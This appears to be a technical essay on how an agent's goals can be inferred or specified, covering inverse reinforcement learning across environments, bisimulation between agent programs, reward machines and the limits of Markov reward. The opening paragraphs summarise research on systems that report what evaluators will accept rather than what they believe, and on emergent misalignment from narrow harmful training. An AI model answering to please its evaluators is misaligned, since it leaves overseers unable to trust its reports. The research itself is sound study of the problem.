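Similar ambiguities affect systems that learn to answer questions. Suppose a system answers questions about the weather from a station's report. Its goal could be to give either the reported wind speed or the actual wind speed. While the instruments work, the same answers satisfy both goals. If the wind gauge jams at zero, the first goal requires the answer "no wind", while the second requires an estimate from the other measurements.

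*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a weather example like this to study how developers could train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers can't observe. The developers can reward only what they can check. A system that reports what it believes and a system that predicts what the evaluators will accept as true earn the same rewards as long as the evaluators are always right. The two systems can give different answers to later questions that the evaluators would get wrong.

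Friedl and colleagues prove that training methods that rely on feedback and depend only on the system's behaviour can't guarantee the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Some of these methods may still be likely to produce it, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings.

Evidence from language models is harder to interpret than the CoinRun results. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects goal misgeneralisation with emergent misalignment, where further training on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, makes a language model behave badly in many other areas. In CoinRun, the experimenters built levels in which two specified goals gave exactly the same reward. It is less clear which goals a set of example texts fits equally well, or whether the language model has a goal at all. One possible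 reading is that the examples fit two goals, giving harmful advice on one subject and giving it on all subjects, and that later tests separate them.

### Demonstrations from several environments

The most direct remedy is to watch the same agent in more than one environment. At the fork, let n and s be the rewards in Y-north and Y-south, measured from a reward of 0 at Z. A long record of a Boltzmann-rational courier's choices at even odds reveals the average, and a second record at three in four for Y-north reveals another:

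0.5n + 0.5s = 2

0.75n + 0.25s = 2

The only solution is n = s = 2, which is goal A. If the second average had been 3, it would have been 4 and 0, which is goal F. Two such equations never conflict. In Skalse and colleagues' theorem, this allowed a wrong reward function to fit the old data, but with data from both environments, it removes the ambiguity. A road with three possible ends would require three suitably different sets of odds.

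An optimal courier makes no mistakes that would reveal his goal, so the dispatcher has to offer him choices that do. She can have him choose between Y for certain and a gamble between X and Z, and change the chance of X each time to find where he switches (2/3 under goal A, 1/3 under goal C). If she halves the remaining range with every offer, ten choices locate the switching point to within 0.001.

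Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh showed in 2017 that a learner that chooses the tasks can identify an expert's reward function if it sees the expert's full policy in each one, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). They also bounded the number of mistakes a learner makes when an adversary chooses the tasks. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant when the expert makes Boltzmann-like errors. The environments must differ enough, and the reward must depend only on the state and action.

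These methods also assume that the goal doesn't change. If the courier drives to Y in summer and to Z in winter, he may have a different goal in each season, but a dispatcher who assumes he has a single goal may conclude that he likes Z only when the roads are icy. She can always explain his behaviour in any one environment with a goal that rewards exactly what he does there. His behaviour in a second environment tests her theory only if the same goal has to explain both.

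### Choosing where to watch

Collecting a demonstration is often harder than changing the environment. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the next environment from a fixed list.

The method measures how much the expert's best policy in each environment changes when the reward changes. If a change in the reward has no effect on the policy, as with potential shaping or rewards in unreachable states, the learner can't detect it from any number of demonstrations in that environment. The learner first goes through the whole list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least about.

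Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase, the worst loss over the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the first phase. For an environment that isn't on the list, there may be a further error that more demonstrations can't reduce, because some parts of the reward may matter there but have no effect on behaviour in any listed environment.

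The experiments tested the method on lists of ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When the environments on a list were equivalent, each left the same ambiguity about the reward, and all methods did about equally well, including direct imitation of the expert. As the environments became less similar, methods that learned from only one of them stopped improving.

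The table shows the results for two kinds of diverse list. In a uniformly diverse list, a reward learned in one environment transfers poorly to all the others. In an arbitrarily diverse list, it transfers well between some pairs and badly between others. The numbers are the worst losses over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
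|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Imitation of the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments made a large difference on the uniformly diverse lists, but choosing which environment to use next was only slightly better than taking them in turn. Choosing helped more on the arbitrarily diverse lists. On both kinds of list, a reward learned in a single environment did worse than simple imitation. Inferring a goal is supposed to help an agent adapt to new conditions, but it can fail to do so if the data leave too much of the goal undetermined.

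In a second experiment, the expert walked through mazes with three possible destinations. A learner that chose the mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner often chose mazes where the expert couldn't reach any destination. If such a maze was otherwise open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary squares had the same reward.

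The first phase is necessary for the proof, but the method did better without it in the arbitrarily diverse lists and the mazes. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that it depends only on the state and action, and that the learner knows the expert's error rate. The guarantee weakens if the learner gets that rate wrong. All the tests used small environments in which a computer can compute the best policy exactly.

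### Choosing without more data

When the demonstrations come from one environment and nobody can collect more, the learner needs a rule for choosing among the goals that fit. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) choose one by fixing the average reward in every state under a reference policy. For the courier who has to unload, fixing the reward for unloading at 0 would select the first of the two goals. If he cares where he unloads, the rule selects the wrong goal, and more data from the same environment won't correct it. Hao and colleagues also require the original data to cover the situations that matter in the new environment. Their main contribution is a way to estimate the chosen reward and the new policy together, which reduces the effect of sampling errors.

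Another rule is to prefer simple goals. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that can change over time, and look for one that changes as rarely as possible or needs as few features as possible. They give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. If a third place becomes available, an agent that likes B will still go to B, while one that dislikes A has no reason to prefer B to the new place. Both explanations are equally simple, so the rule can't decide between them.

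*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three kinds of rule. Suppose a dispatcher knows only that an optimal courier chose X, and the road to X then closes. A best-case method picks any goal that fits that choice and acts on it. If it picks goal D, it sends the courier to Z. A worst-case method minimises the largest possible loss. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, it chooses between the two remaining towns by a fair coin toss, because going straight to either one could lose 2, while the toss loses at most 1 on average.

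Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over all the goals that fit. A policy's score is a sum of rewards, so its average score under many reward functions equals its score under their average. The agent can therefore plan with just the average reward function, which they call the centroid.

The average depends on how much weight each goal gets. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies. Suppose an agent can turn left, which ends the trip, or right, which leads to a second junction with two more roads. If we draw all four rewards at random from this range and γ is 0.9, turning right is best about 62 per cent of the time, because the agent can then take the better of the two further roads. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and advantages that the rewards produce. This gives every deterministic policy equal weight in the original environment,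 though not necessarily in the new one.

For an optimal expert, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the action he took in each state he visited and 0 to the other actions. In a state he never visited, every action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. When the road to X closes, Y and Z both have a reward of 0, so the dispatcher can't use the centroid to choose between them. For a Boltzmann-rational courier with goal A and β = 1, the centroid assigns rewards of 0, −1 and −3 to X, Y and Z. The differences between these rewards are the same as in goal A, so she can correctly send him to Y. The method requires knowing which kind of expert produced the data.

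The centroid rewards actions, but the expert may have cared about something else. Lazzati and Metelli tried it on a grid where the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The new environment reversed the controls, so the action that used to move the agent right moved it left. The centroid still rewards that action in each square where the expert used it. If the expert wanted to reach something on the right, the action now takes the agent away from it.

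## Two task automata and two agent programs

A designer can also write a goal as an automaton or a program, whose internal state changes as the agent acts. Two of these can differ in the number and names of their states, so we can't compare them entry by entry like two tables of rewards. We have to compare their behaviour step by step, and there is more than one way to do this.

### Two shoppers in a café

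Olga enters a café, looks at the counter and then orders tea or coffee. Clara decides between tea and coffee at the door, so once inside she can order only the drink she chose. We can describe each customer as a transition system, which is a set of states with labelled steps between them.

| | State after entering | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Olga | Undecided | enter; enter, tea; enter, coffee |
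| Clara | Tea only or coffee only | enter; enter, tea; enter, coffee |

A trace is a sequence of steps that a system can take from its starting state. Two systems are trace-equivalent if they have the same traces, as Olga and Clara do. But if the café has run out of tea, Olga orders coffee, while Clara may reach the counter and find nothing she is willing to order.

Bisimulation captures this difference. A relation R between the states of two systems is a bisimulation if, for every pair (p, q) in R:

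- whenever p can take a step labelled a to some p', q can take a step labelled a to some q', with (p', q') in R
- whenever q can take a step labelled a to some q', p can take a step labelled a to some p', with (p', q') in R

Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their starting states. Olga and Clara are not bisimilar. When Clara enters, committed to tea, Olga can match this only by entering too, so any bisimulation R that paired their starting states would also have to pair Clara's tea-only state with Olga's undecided state. But Olga can then order coffee and Clara can't, so no such R exists.

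Bisimulation requires one matching between two systems that still works when they take turns leading. Two systems can fail this test even if each can copy the other separately. Suppose a third shopper, Dora, sometimes commits to tea at the door and otherwise stays undecided. Olga can copy anything Dora does, and Dora can copy anything Olga does by staying undecided. But if Dora moves first and commits to tea, and Olga moves next and orders coffee, Dora can't follow.

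In a deterministic system, no state has two steps with the same label. The history therefore determines the state, so trace-equivalent deterministic systems are always bisimilar. Clara's system isn't deterministic, because "enter" can lead to either of two states.

### Shoppers in a larger system

Bisimilarity is a congruence for the usual ways of combining systems. Suppose p and q are bisimilar, and each runs alongside a third system r, such as a barista. The list of all such pairs, "p with r" and "q with r", is a bisimulation. A step of "p with r" comes from p alone, from r alone, or from both together, as when a shopper orders and the barista serves. If p moves, q can copy it and reach a bisimilar state. If r moves, it can make the same move alongside q. The new states are therefore again a pair on the list. Similar arguments work for putting an action before a system and for offering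 a choice between two systems.

These combinations also preserve trace equivalence, but only because it ignores where a system gets stuck. In a café without tea, both shoppers have the traces "enter" and "enter, coffee". If we instead compare only finished histories, after which nothing more can happen, the shoppers match in a fully stocked café. Without tea, they differ, because "enter" is a finished history for Clara but not for Olga. Having the same finished histories is therefore not a congruence.

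Bisimilarity is also easier to check in finite systems. A program starts with all the states of both systems in one group. It splits a group whenever some of its states can take a step with a given label into a given group and others can't. When no more splits are possible, states in the same group are bisimilar. For the shoppers, the first round separates states that allow different orders. The second separates the two starting states, because entering takes Olga to an undecided state and Clara never reaches one. In 1987, Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan showed how to do this in time roughly proportional to m log n, for n states and m steps.

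The standard test for trace equivalence keeps track of the set of states a system could be in after each history. A system with n states can have up to 2ⁿ such sets, or about a billion for 30 states. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case.

### The same agent in two languages

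Agent programming languages describe an agent by its beliefs, its goals and its rules for choosing plans. In AgentSpeak(L), a rule specifies a plan that may achieve a goal when the agent has certain beliefs. If a courier's plan for delivering a parcel includes the subgoal of getting a key, that subgoal triggers an event. The agent then looks for a rule about getting keys and puts the resulting plan on top of the one it was following. AgentSpeak(L) calls this stack of plans an intention. Another language, 3APL, has no direct counterpart to events or intentions. Its goals include the plans the agent has adopted, which are built from actions, tests and subgoals.

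*A Formal Embedding of AgentSpeak(L) in 3APL* (Hindriks, de Boer and colleagues, 1998) proves that 3APL can simulate every AgentSpeak(L) agent. The agents' steps have no labels, so the proof compares the agents themselves. A function O picks out the observable part of an agent, and matched agents must have the same observables. A step that leaves the observables unchanged is internal. The proof uses a looser relation, weak bisimulation, in which one agent may match the other's internal step with any number of internal steps, including none.

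What counts as behaviour therefore depends on O. Adopting a plan is an internal step if O gives only the agent's beliefs, but the other agent has to match that step if O also gives the agent's goals.

Because weak bisimilarity ignores internal steps, it is not a congruence for choice. A shopper who thinks for a moment and then orders tea is weakly bisimilar to one who orders tea immediately. If both are also given the option of ordering coffee instead, they are no longer weakly bisimilar, because the first can silently rule out coffee by starting to think about tea, while the second keeps both options until she orders.

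Since the two languages describe agents differently, Hindriks and colleagues use a translation from AgentSpeak(L) agents to 3APL agents and a decoder that turns 3APL observables back into AgentSpeak(L) ones. The translated agent must be able to do everything the original can, and nothing else that an observer would notice. This alone would prove little, because any general-purpose programming language can simulate any other. They therefore also require each AgentSpeak(L) operator to have a fixed counterpart in 3APL that combines the translated parts.

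The proof first removes events from AgentSpeak(L) and then turns its intentions into 3APL goals. Events are therefore redundant, just as a "repeat until" loop is redundant in a language that has "while". An agent with an intention in AgentSpeak(L) and an agent with a goal in 3APL can also behave in the same way, so the word a program uses for something doesn't settle whether it is a goal. The result shows that 3APL can simulate AgentSpeak(L), but it doesn't show the reverse.

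*An Embedding of ConGolog in 3APL* (Hindriks, Lespérance and Levesque, 2000) applied the method to ConGolog, a language for programming robots. ConGolog identifies a situation with the whole history of actions that led to it, while a 3APL agent has only its current beliefs. Suppose a robot can open a door only if its last two actions were getting the key and unlocking the door. A 3APL agent can't check this from its current beliefs, so the comparison covers only conditions that depend on the current situation.

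ConGolog can express the difference between the shoppers. Olga's program is

enter ; (tea | coffee)

and Clara's is

(enter ; tea) | (enter ; coffee)

where a semicolon means "then" and a bar means "or". Another operator runs a second program only when the first can't take a step. If the second program is to go home, then in a café without tea Olga always has a coffee first, while Clara may go home without a drink. Even their traces now differ, so trace equivalence is not a congruence for this operator.

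An agent's behaviour also depends on how it chooses among its goals and plans, which is called its deliberation strategy. Two couriers with the same beliefs, goals and rules will act differently if one finishes each delivery before starting the next and the other alternates between them. *The Agent Programming Language Meta-APL* describes a language that can express both an agent's program and its deliberation strategy. The paper's translations from other languages into Meta-APL include the strategy as well as the program, and equivalence again means weak bisimulation.

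### Checking a model instead of the program

Bisimulation also justifies checking a simpler model in place of a program. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) automatically turn specifications in vGOAL, a language for autonomous decisions, into transition systems for standard checking software. Each state records every agent's beliefs and current goal. Two states match if the same facts follow from the agents' beliefs and every successor of one state matches a successor of the other. Matching ignores the names of actions, so the checker can detect that a robot used a forbidden action only if the action affects the robots' beliefs.

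Yang and Holvoet prove that the generated transition system is bisimilar to the specification. Bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas of computation tree logic, which describes what is possible or unavoidable from each point onwards. Any safety property that holds for the transition system therefore also holds for the specification. Trace equivalence wouldn't be enough, because Olga and Clara have the same traces, but "Once inside, the shopper can order coffee" is always true of Olga and not of Clara.

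In probabilistic models, matched states must also have the same total probability of moving into each group of matching states. A robot that fails to dock in two indistinguishable ways, with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06, matches one that fails in one way with probability 0.1.

In the case study, three robots carry workpieces around a warehouse. When each robot had one identical delivery to make, the model had 1,799 states and took about 90 seconds to generate. With three deliveries each, it had 45,743 states and took about seven hours to generate, plus another 24 minutes to check. Efficient algorithms can only partly offset such rapid growth in the number of states.

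Yang and Holvoet also remove repeated goals from a single robot's list to find errors faster. They reason that repeating a delivery leads to no new states, which assumes that the robot starts the repeat in circumstances it has already met. If it does, the shorter list preserves the set of reachable states, which is enough to check for unsafe ones. It doesn't preserve behaviour, because a robot with five deliveries keeps working after a robot with one has stopped.

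### A machine for the patrol task

Rewards can depend on the past in the same way as the robot's ability to open the door. A reward machine stores the relevant part of the past in a finite automaton. It consists of

(U, u_I, AP, δ_u, δ_r)

where U is a finite set of nodes, u_I the initial node and AP the set of events. From each node and event, δ_u gives the next node and δ_r gives the reward. Designers can write such a machine by hand or, for some tasks, translate it from a formula of temporal logic.

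Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use the example of a robot that must patrol four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. The rooms make up a grid of 16 squares, and the event at each step is the room the robot is in. Suppose a completed round earns a reward of 1.

| Node | Event that moves the machine on | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
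| u0 | A | u1 | 0 |
| u1 | B | u2 | 0 |
| u2 | C | u3 | 0 |
| u3 | D | u0 | 1 |

Every other event leaves the node unchanged and earns no reward. If the robot spends three steps in A, then enters B and then C, the machine goes from u0 to u1, stays there for two steps, then moves to u2 and u3. Entering D then earns the reward and starts a new round.

A reward function that depends only on the squares can't express this task, because the best move from room B may be towards C or D, depending on which rooms the robot has already visited. If we treat each combination of square and node as a state, there are 16 × 4 = 64 states, and the reward again depends only on the current transition, so the methods for ordinary reward functions apply.

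### Same rewards or same behaviour

Two reward machines are input-output equivalent if they give the same rewards for every sequence of events. Since the machines are deterministic, this is the same as bisimilarity when each step is labelled with its event and reward.

The splitting procedure therefore finds the smallest equivalent machine, which is unique apart from the names of the nodes. In the patrol machine, it first separates u3 from the other nodes, because u3 is the only one where D earns a reward. It then separates u2, because C leads from there to u3, and finally u1, because B leads from there to u2. No two nodes are left in the same group, so the machine can't be any smaller. An eight-node machine that also tracked whether the round was odd or even would shrink to the same four nodes.

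Shehab and colleagues define a looser notion, policy equivalence, which compares the behaviour that two machines produce in a given environment. Their agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly, with weight λ. This gives it a single best policy, in which it takes better actions more often, as a Boltzmann-rational agent does. The policy depends on the square and the node, but an observer can't see the node. Shehab and colleagues therefore describe behaviour by a prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action for every square s and every sequence of events σ that could have led there:

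π_tree(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u), where u is the node that the machine reaches after σ

Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they lead to the same prefix tree policy.

Input-output equivalent machines are always policy-equivalent, but the reverse is false. Suppose γ = 0.9, and we give u1 a potential of 0.5 and the other nodes a potential of 0. Moving from u0 to u1 now earns 0.45, each further step at u1 earns −0.05, and moving on to u2 earns −0.5. The rewards are different, but the robot behaves the same way because this is potential shaping. Policy-equivalent machines can also differ in how they respond to a sequence of events that never happens in the environment. However, doubling the reward for a completed round changes the policy if λ stays the same, just as doubling the courier's rewards changed how often he made mistakes.

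### Finding a machine from behaviour

Shehab and colleagues infer a machine from the prefix tree policy without seeing any rewards or nodes. If the robot behaves differently in the same square after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. For example, a robot in room B heads for C after visiting A and B, but for D after visiting A, B, C and B again, so the machine must have at least two nodes.

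The method turns these facts into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, in which a program looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of constraints. For each node i, event k and node j, a variable is true if k leads from i to j. The constraints require each event to lead from each node to exactly one node, and any two histories with different behaviour to end in different nodes. The search starts with one node and adds another whenever the constraints have no solution, so it finds a machine with as few nodes as possible. A standard method then infers the numerical rewards.

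Histories can be arbitrarily long, but only a limited length is necessary. If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u_max nodes, histories of up to

|S| × u_max²

events guarantee a policy-equivalent machine. To see why, imagine running the true machine and a candidate side by side. The environment's state and the two nodes together can take at most |S| × u_max² values, so a longer history must repeat one of them. We can cut out everything between the repeats without changing where either machine ends up. If a long history reveals a mistake in the candidate, a shorter one therefore reveals it too.

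For the patrol task, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 events, but histories of six events were enough in practice.

| Task | Longest history | Pairs of histories to separate | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 6 | 168,341 | 7.0 s |
| Patrol, ignoring repeated events | 6 | 7,264 | 0.8 s |
| Patrol with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 241,435 | 2.9 s |
| Stacking blocks in three arrangements | 9 | 31,656 | 0.6 s |
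| Stacking blocks, with one arrangement to avoid | 8 | 24,763 | 0.5 s |

In the first four cases, every solution was the true machine with its nodes renamed. The hallway required longer histories because the robot now passes through it between rooms, so reaching u3 takes five events instead of three.

In the last task, the robot had to stack the blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through d. If it succeeded, it received a reward of 1 on every step from then on. If it passed through d, it received 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions could not change its reward, so it behaved the same way after success and failure, moving the blocks at random.

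The true machine has four nodes, but more than 1,000 four-node structures fitted the data. Only one three-node structure did, not counting renamed versions. A three-node machine can use a single node for both success and failure. It can also give a reward of 10 once for completing the stack, which at γ = 0.9 is worth as much as a reward of 1 on every step forever. The smaller machine is just as good for predicting the robot's actions, but its current node doesn't show whether the robot has ruined the task.

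### Learning the events as well

In these experiments, the observer knows which squares belong to which room. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) drop this assumption in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. Their SAT problem also includes variables for the label of each square, so the solver has to find the rooms and the machine together. The bound on the length of histories stays the same.

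In the patrol task, histories of up to nine squares were enough to recover both. The solver found 36 solutions, one for each combination of the six ways to rename the nodes and the six ways to rename the labels. But the number of pairs of histories with different behaviour rose to about 414 million. These took up almost 25 gigabytes, and the solver used only a random sample of them.

The researchers therefore tried a more selective method, which starts with short histories and collects candidate machines that fit them. It then looks for two longer histories that lead to the same node in about half the candidates and to different nodes in the other half. If the expert behaves differently after these two histories, every candidate in the first half is wrong. If the expert behaves the same way, no candidate is ruled out, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

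In the patrol task, histories of up to six squares left 1,152 candidates. By the time histories reached 13 squares, the selective method had reduced these to the 36 correct solutions in 96.6 per cent of 30 trials, while choosing histories at random left an average of 378 candidates. The selective method took about an hour, compared with two hours for the full search, and needed only 0.15 gigabytes for the pairs.

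Shehab and colleagues point out that their stopping rule may be too strict, since it waits until all the remaining candidates are the same apart from renaming. It could stop earlier if it could test whether those candidates were policy-equivalent. A more serious limitation is that both methods assume exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities. Estimates from a finite number of runs would make identical behaviour look slightly different, and each false difference could force the solver to add spurious nodes.

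### Machines with noisy rewards

Similar problems arise when a program learns a reward machine from noisy rewards. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, give the example of an agent that has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to market. The payment varies with the purity of the ore and the market price. An ordinary reward machine can't give different rewards for the same sequence of events, and if no sequence recurs, a learner may add nodes to explain the noise.

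A stochastic reward machine gives a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Two such machines are equivalent in expectation if, for every sequence of events, they give the same average reward at every step. For example, a machine that always gives a reward of 1.1 for platinum is equivalent to one that gives a reward drawn uniformly from 0.9 to 1.3, if the two are otherwise identical. Corazza and colleagues prove that equivalent machines have the same optimal policy, because a policy's score is an average that depends only on the average rewards.

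At the courier's fork, a similar equivalence held only for particular odds. Here the equivalence holds in every environment, because the machine draws the reward after the event has happened. But it doesn't hold for an agent that cares about risk. An agent that needs to earn at least 1 might choose gold at a guaranteed price of 1 over platinum at a price between 0.9 and 1.3, but would choose platinum if its price were always 1.1.

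To learn a stochastic machine, Corazza and colleagues assume a known limit ε on the noise. They search for the smallest machine whose average rewards are all within ε of the observed rewards, and then improve its estimates of the averages. The method can fail if the noise hides a real difference. Suppose one event gives rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 1, so that ε is 0.5. All the rewards for the first event are within 0.5 of both averages, 0.15 and 0.5, so the method may assign both events the same average.

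In the mining task, the method found the optimal policy faster than one that replayed each surprising run 20 times and averaged the rewards. A method for ordinary reward machines inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming task, where the agent had to plant, water, harvest and sell, the averaging method got stuck because the same run rarely happened twice. Without the noise, all three methods did equally well.

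## Goals that one language can state and another cannot

A reward machine can express the goal of patrolling four rooms in order, but a reward function that depends only on the robot's square can't. Many other pairs of goal languages have similar gaps. The size of a gap depends on whether the designer knows the environment and on what has to match, since it is easier to find a reward function with the intended best policy than one that ranks every policy correctly.

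### Two rounds and two roads

Suppose a courier makes one round every morning and one every evening, each by either the coast road or the hill road. His employer wants him to check both roads every day, in either order. Two policies are acceptable: coast then hill, and hill then coast. The other two use the same road twice.

The state is the round, and morning and evening alternate whatever he does. If he starts in the morning and γ is 0.9, the mornings have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, and the evenings have 0.9 times that, or 4.74. The score of a policy is therefore

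J = 5.26 × (reward for the morning road) + 4.74 × (reward for the evening road)

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to a sum that includes all four rewards once: coast and hill in the morning, coast and hill in the evening. So do the scores of the two unacceptable ones, which means that

J(coast, hill) + J(hill, coast) = J(coast, coast) + J(hill, hill)

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward function can rank them this way. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes both unacceptable ones optimal.

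This is a version of a counterexample from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* shows that changing γ or the transition probabilities doesn't help. A policy that isn't optimal can always change its action in one state without lowering its score. Here, changing one road turns an acceptable policy into an unacceptable one. So if the unacceptable policies are to score lower, both acceptable policies must be optimal, which means each takes a best road on each round. But the two acceptable policies take different roads from each other on each round, so both roads must be best on both rounds, and all four policies tie.

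A reward machine solves the problem because it has memory. It can record which road the courier takes in the morning and give a reward of 1 if the courier takes the other road in the evening. The acceptable policies then score 4.74 and the others score 0.

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. An example of the third is reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point in under twenty. For each kind, they prove that some tasks in some environments have no matching reward function. The two-state counterexample works for all three.

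Whether a reward can express a set of acceptable policies may depend on whether those policies have to tie. Suppose the employer accepts any policy that uses the coast road at least once. A reward of 1 for each coast trip ranks the three acceptable policies, which score 10, 5.26 and 4.74, above the unacceptable one, which scores 0. But if the three have to tie for first place, then by the equation above the fourth must tie with them.

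Abel and Ho restate the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of policies. The original theorem is only that some environments have one. The stronger version is false because, in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set of policies.

### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. For each policy, it calculates how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's score is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Requiring one policy to score at least ε more than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm can then use linear programming, a standard method, to search for rewards that satisfy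 all the inequalities with ε above 0.

For the courier, coast-hill must score at least ε more than coast-coast, and hill-coast must score at least ε more than hill-hill. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the equal sums leaves 0 ≥ 2ε, which is impossible for positive ε, so the algorithm reports that no such reward function exists.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but the algorithm only needs to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. On a 9 × 9 grid with four actions there are about 6 × 10⁴⁸ policies, but only 243 differ from a given policy in one square. Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one through single-state changes that never lower its score. If these changes lead from an unacceptable policy into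 the acceptable set, they must pass through a neighbour, so if the neighbours score lower than every acceptable policy, every other unacceptable policy does too.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but only if the rewards can be any numbers. If they must come from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

The same method can search for one reward function that works in several environments, but there may be none, even if the task is expressible in each environment separately. Suppose the employer ranks the policy with two coast trips first, the two policies with one coast trip equal second, and the policy with none last. If the courier starts in the morning, coast rewards of 0.9 in the morning and 1 in the evening produce the tie, because 5.26 × 0.9 ≈ 4.74. If he starts in the evening, the weights swap, so the rewards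 must swap too. Only rewarding the two roads equally produces the tie in both cases, and that makes all four policies tie.

Abel and colleagues ran experiments in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In almost every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

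They also designed a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The acceptable policies never moved towards the fire from a neighbouring square and relied on slips to get past it. A Q-learner trained on the designed reward soon found one of these policies. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire made other policies optimal, so it led to slightly different behaviour.

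### When preferences and rewards match

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. The courier's employer appears to refute it, but *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) objects to defining goals by policies. If a goal is just a list of acceptable policies, an agent needs little intelligence to pursue it, because the agent only has to carry out a policy on the list. Some of Abel and colleagues' inexpressible tasks also require the agent to care about what it would do in states it can never reach.

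Bowling and colleagues start instead from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. These preferences don't depend on the environment. One policy is better than another if, for all histories of some length or longer, the agent prefers what the first policy produces to what the second produces.

Their first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. These ensure that some utility function u on histories represents the preferences. They also ensure that a reward exists, because one can reward each step with the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes it depend only on the latest step. It says that if the same step t comes before two histories A and B,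 the difference between them shrinks by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, as an axiom of indifference between two gambles. When γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets a good lunch or a bad one, and only one of the lunches has a queue. Under the axiom, she doesn't mind which one it is.

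The reward follows in one step. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A)

so u(t) is the reward for step t, and applying the equation repeatedly gives a discounted sum. Conversely, any preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five axioms.

The preferences of the courier's employer violate the fifth axiom. If the courier takes the coast road in the morning, the employer prefers the hill road in the evening, and vice versa. Under the axiom, the morning's road can weaken the employer's preference between the two evening roads but cannot reverse it.

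The discount in this theorem can vary from step to step. It can be 0 where an episode ends and 1 where the agent cares equally about now and later, so a single fixed γ can't express everything the axioms allow. The rewards are unique up to a positive multiple, a much stricter condition than policy-order equivalence. Potential shaping can change these preferences because they also cover unfinished histories, where the potential of the last state still counts.

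Bowling and colleagues say that their result identifies the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than confirming or refuting it. Someone who finds the employer's request sensible can conclude that rationality doesn't require the fifth axiom, but a defender of the axiom can reply that the description of the state, "the evening round", should have included the road he took that morning.

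### Reaching the goal eventually

In linear temporal logic, a goal is a formula about a whole run. Formulas combine simple statements, such as "the courier is at the depot", using "not", "or", "next" and "until". These operators are enough to define "eventually" and "always".

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ◇ customer | He reaches the customer at some point |
| □ ¬ crash | He never crashes |
| □◇ depot | He returns to the depot again and again, forever |
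| ◇□ home | At some point he gets home and stays there |
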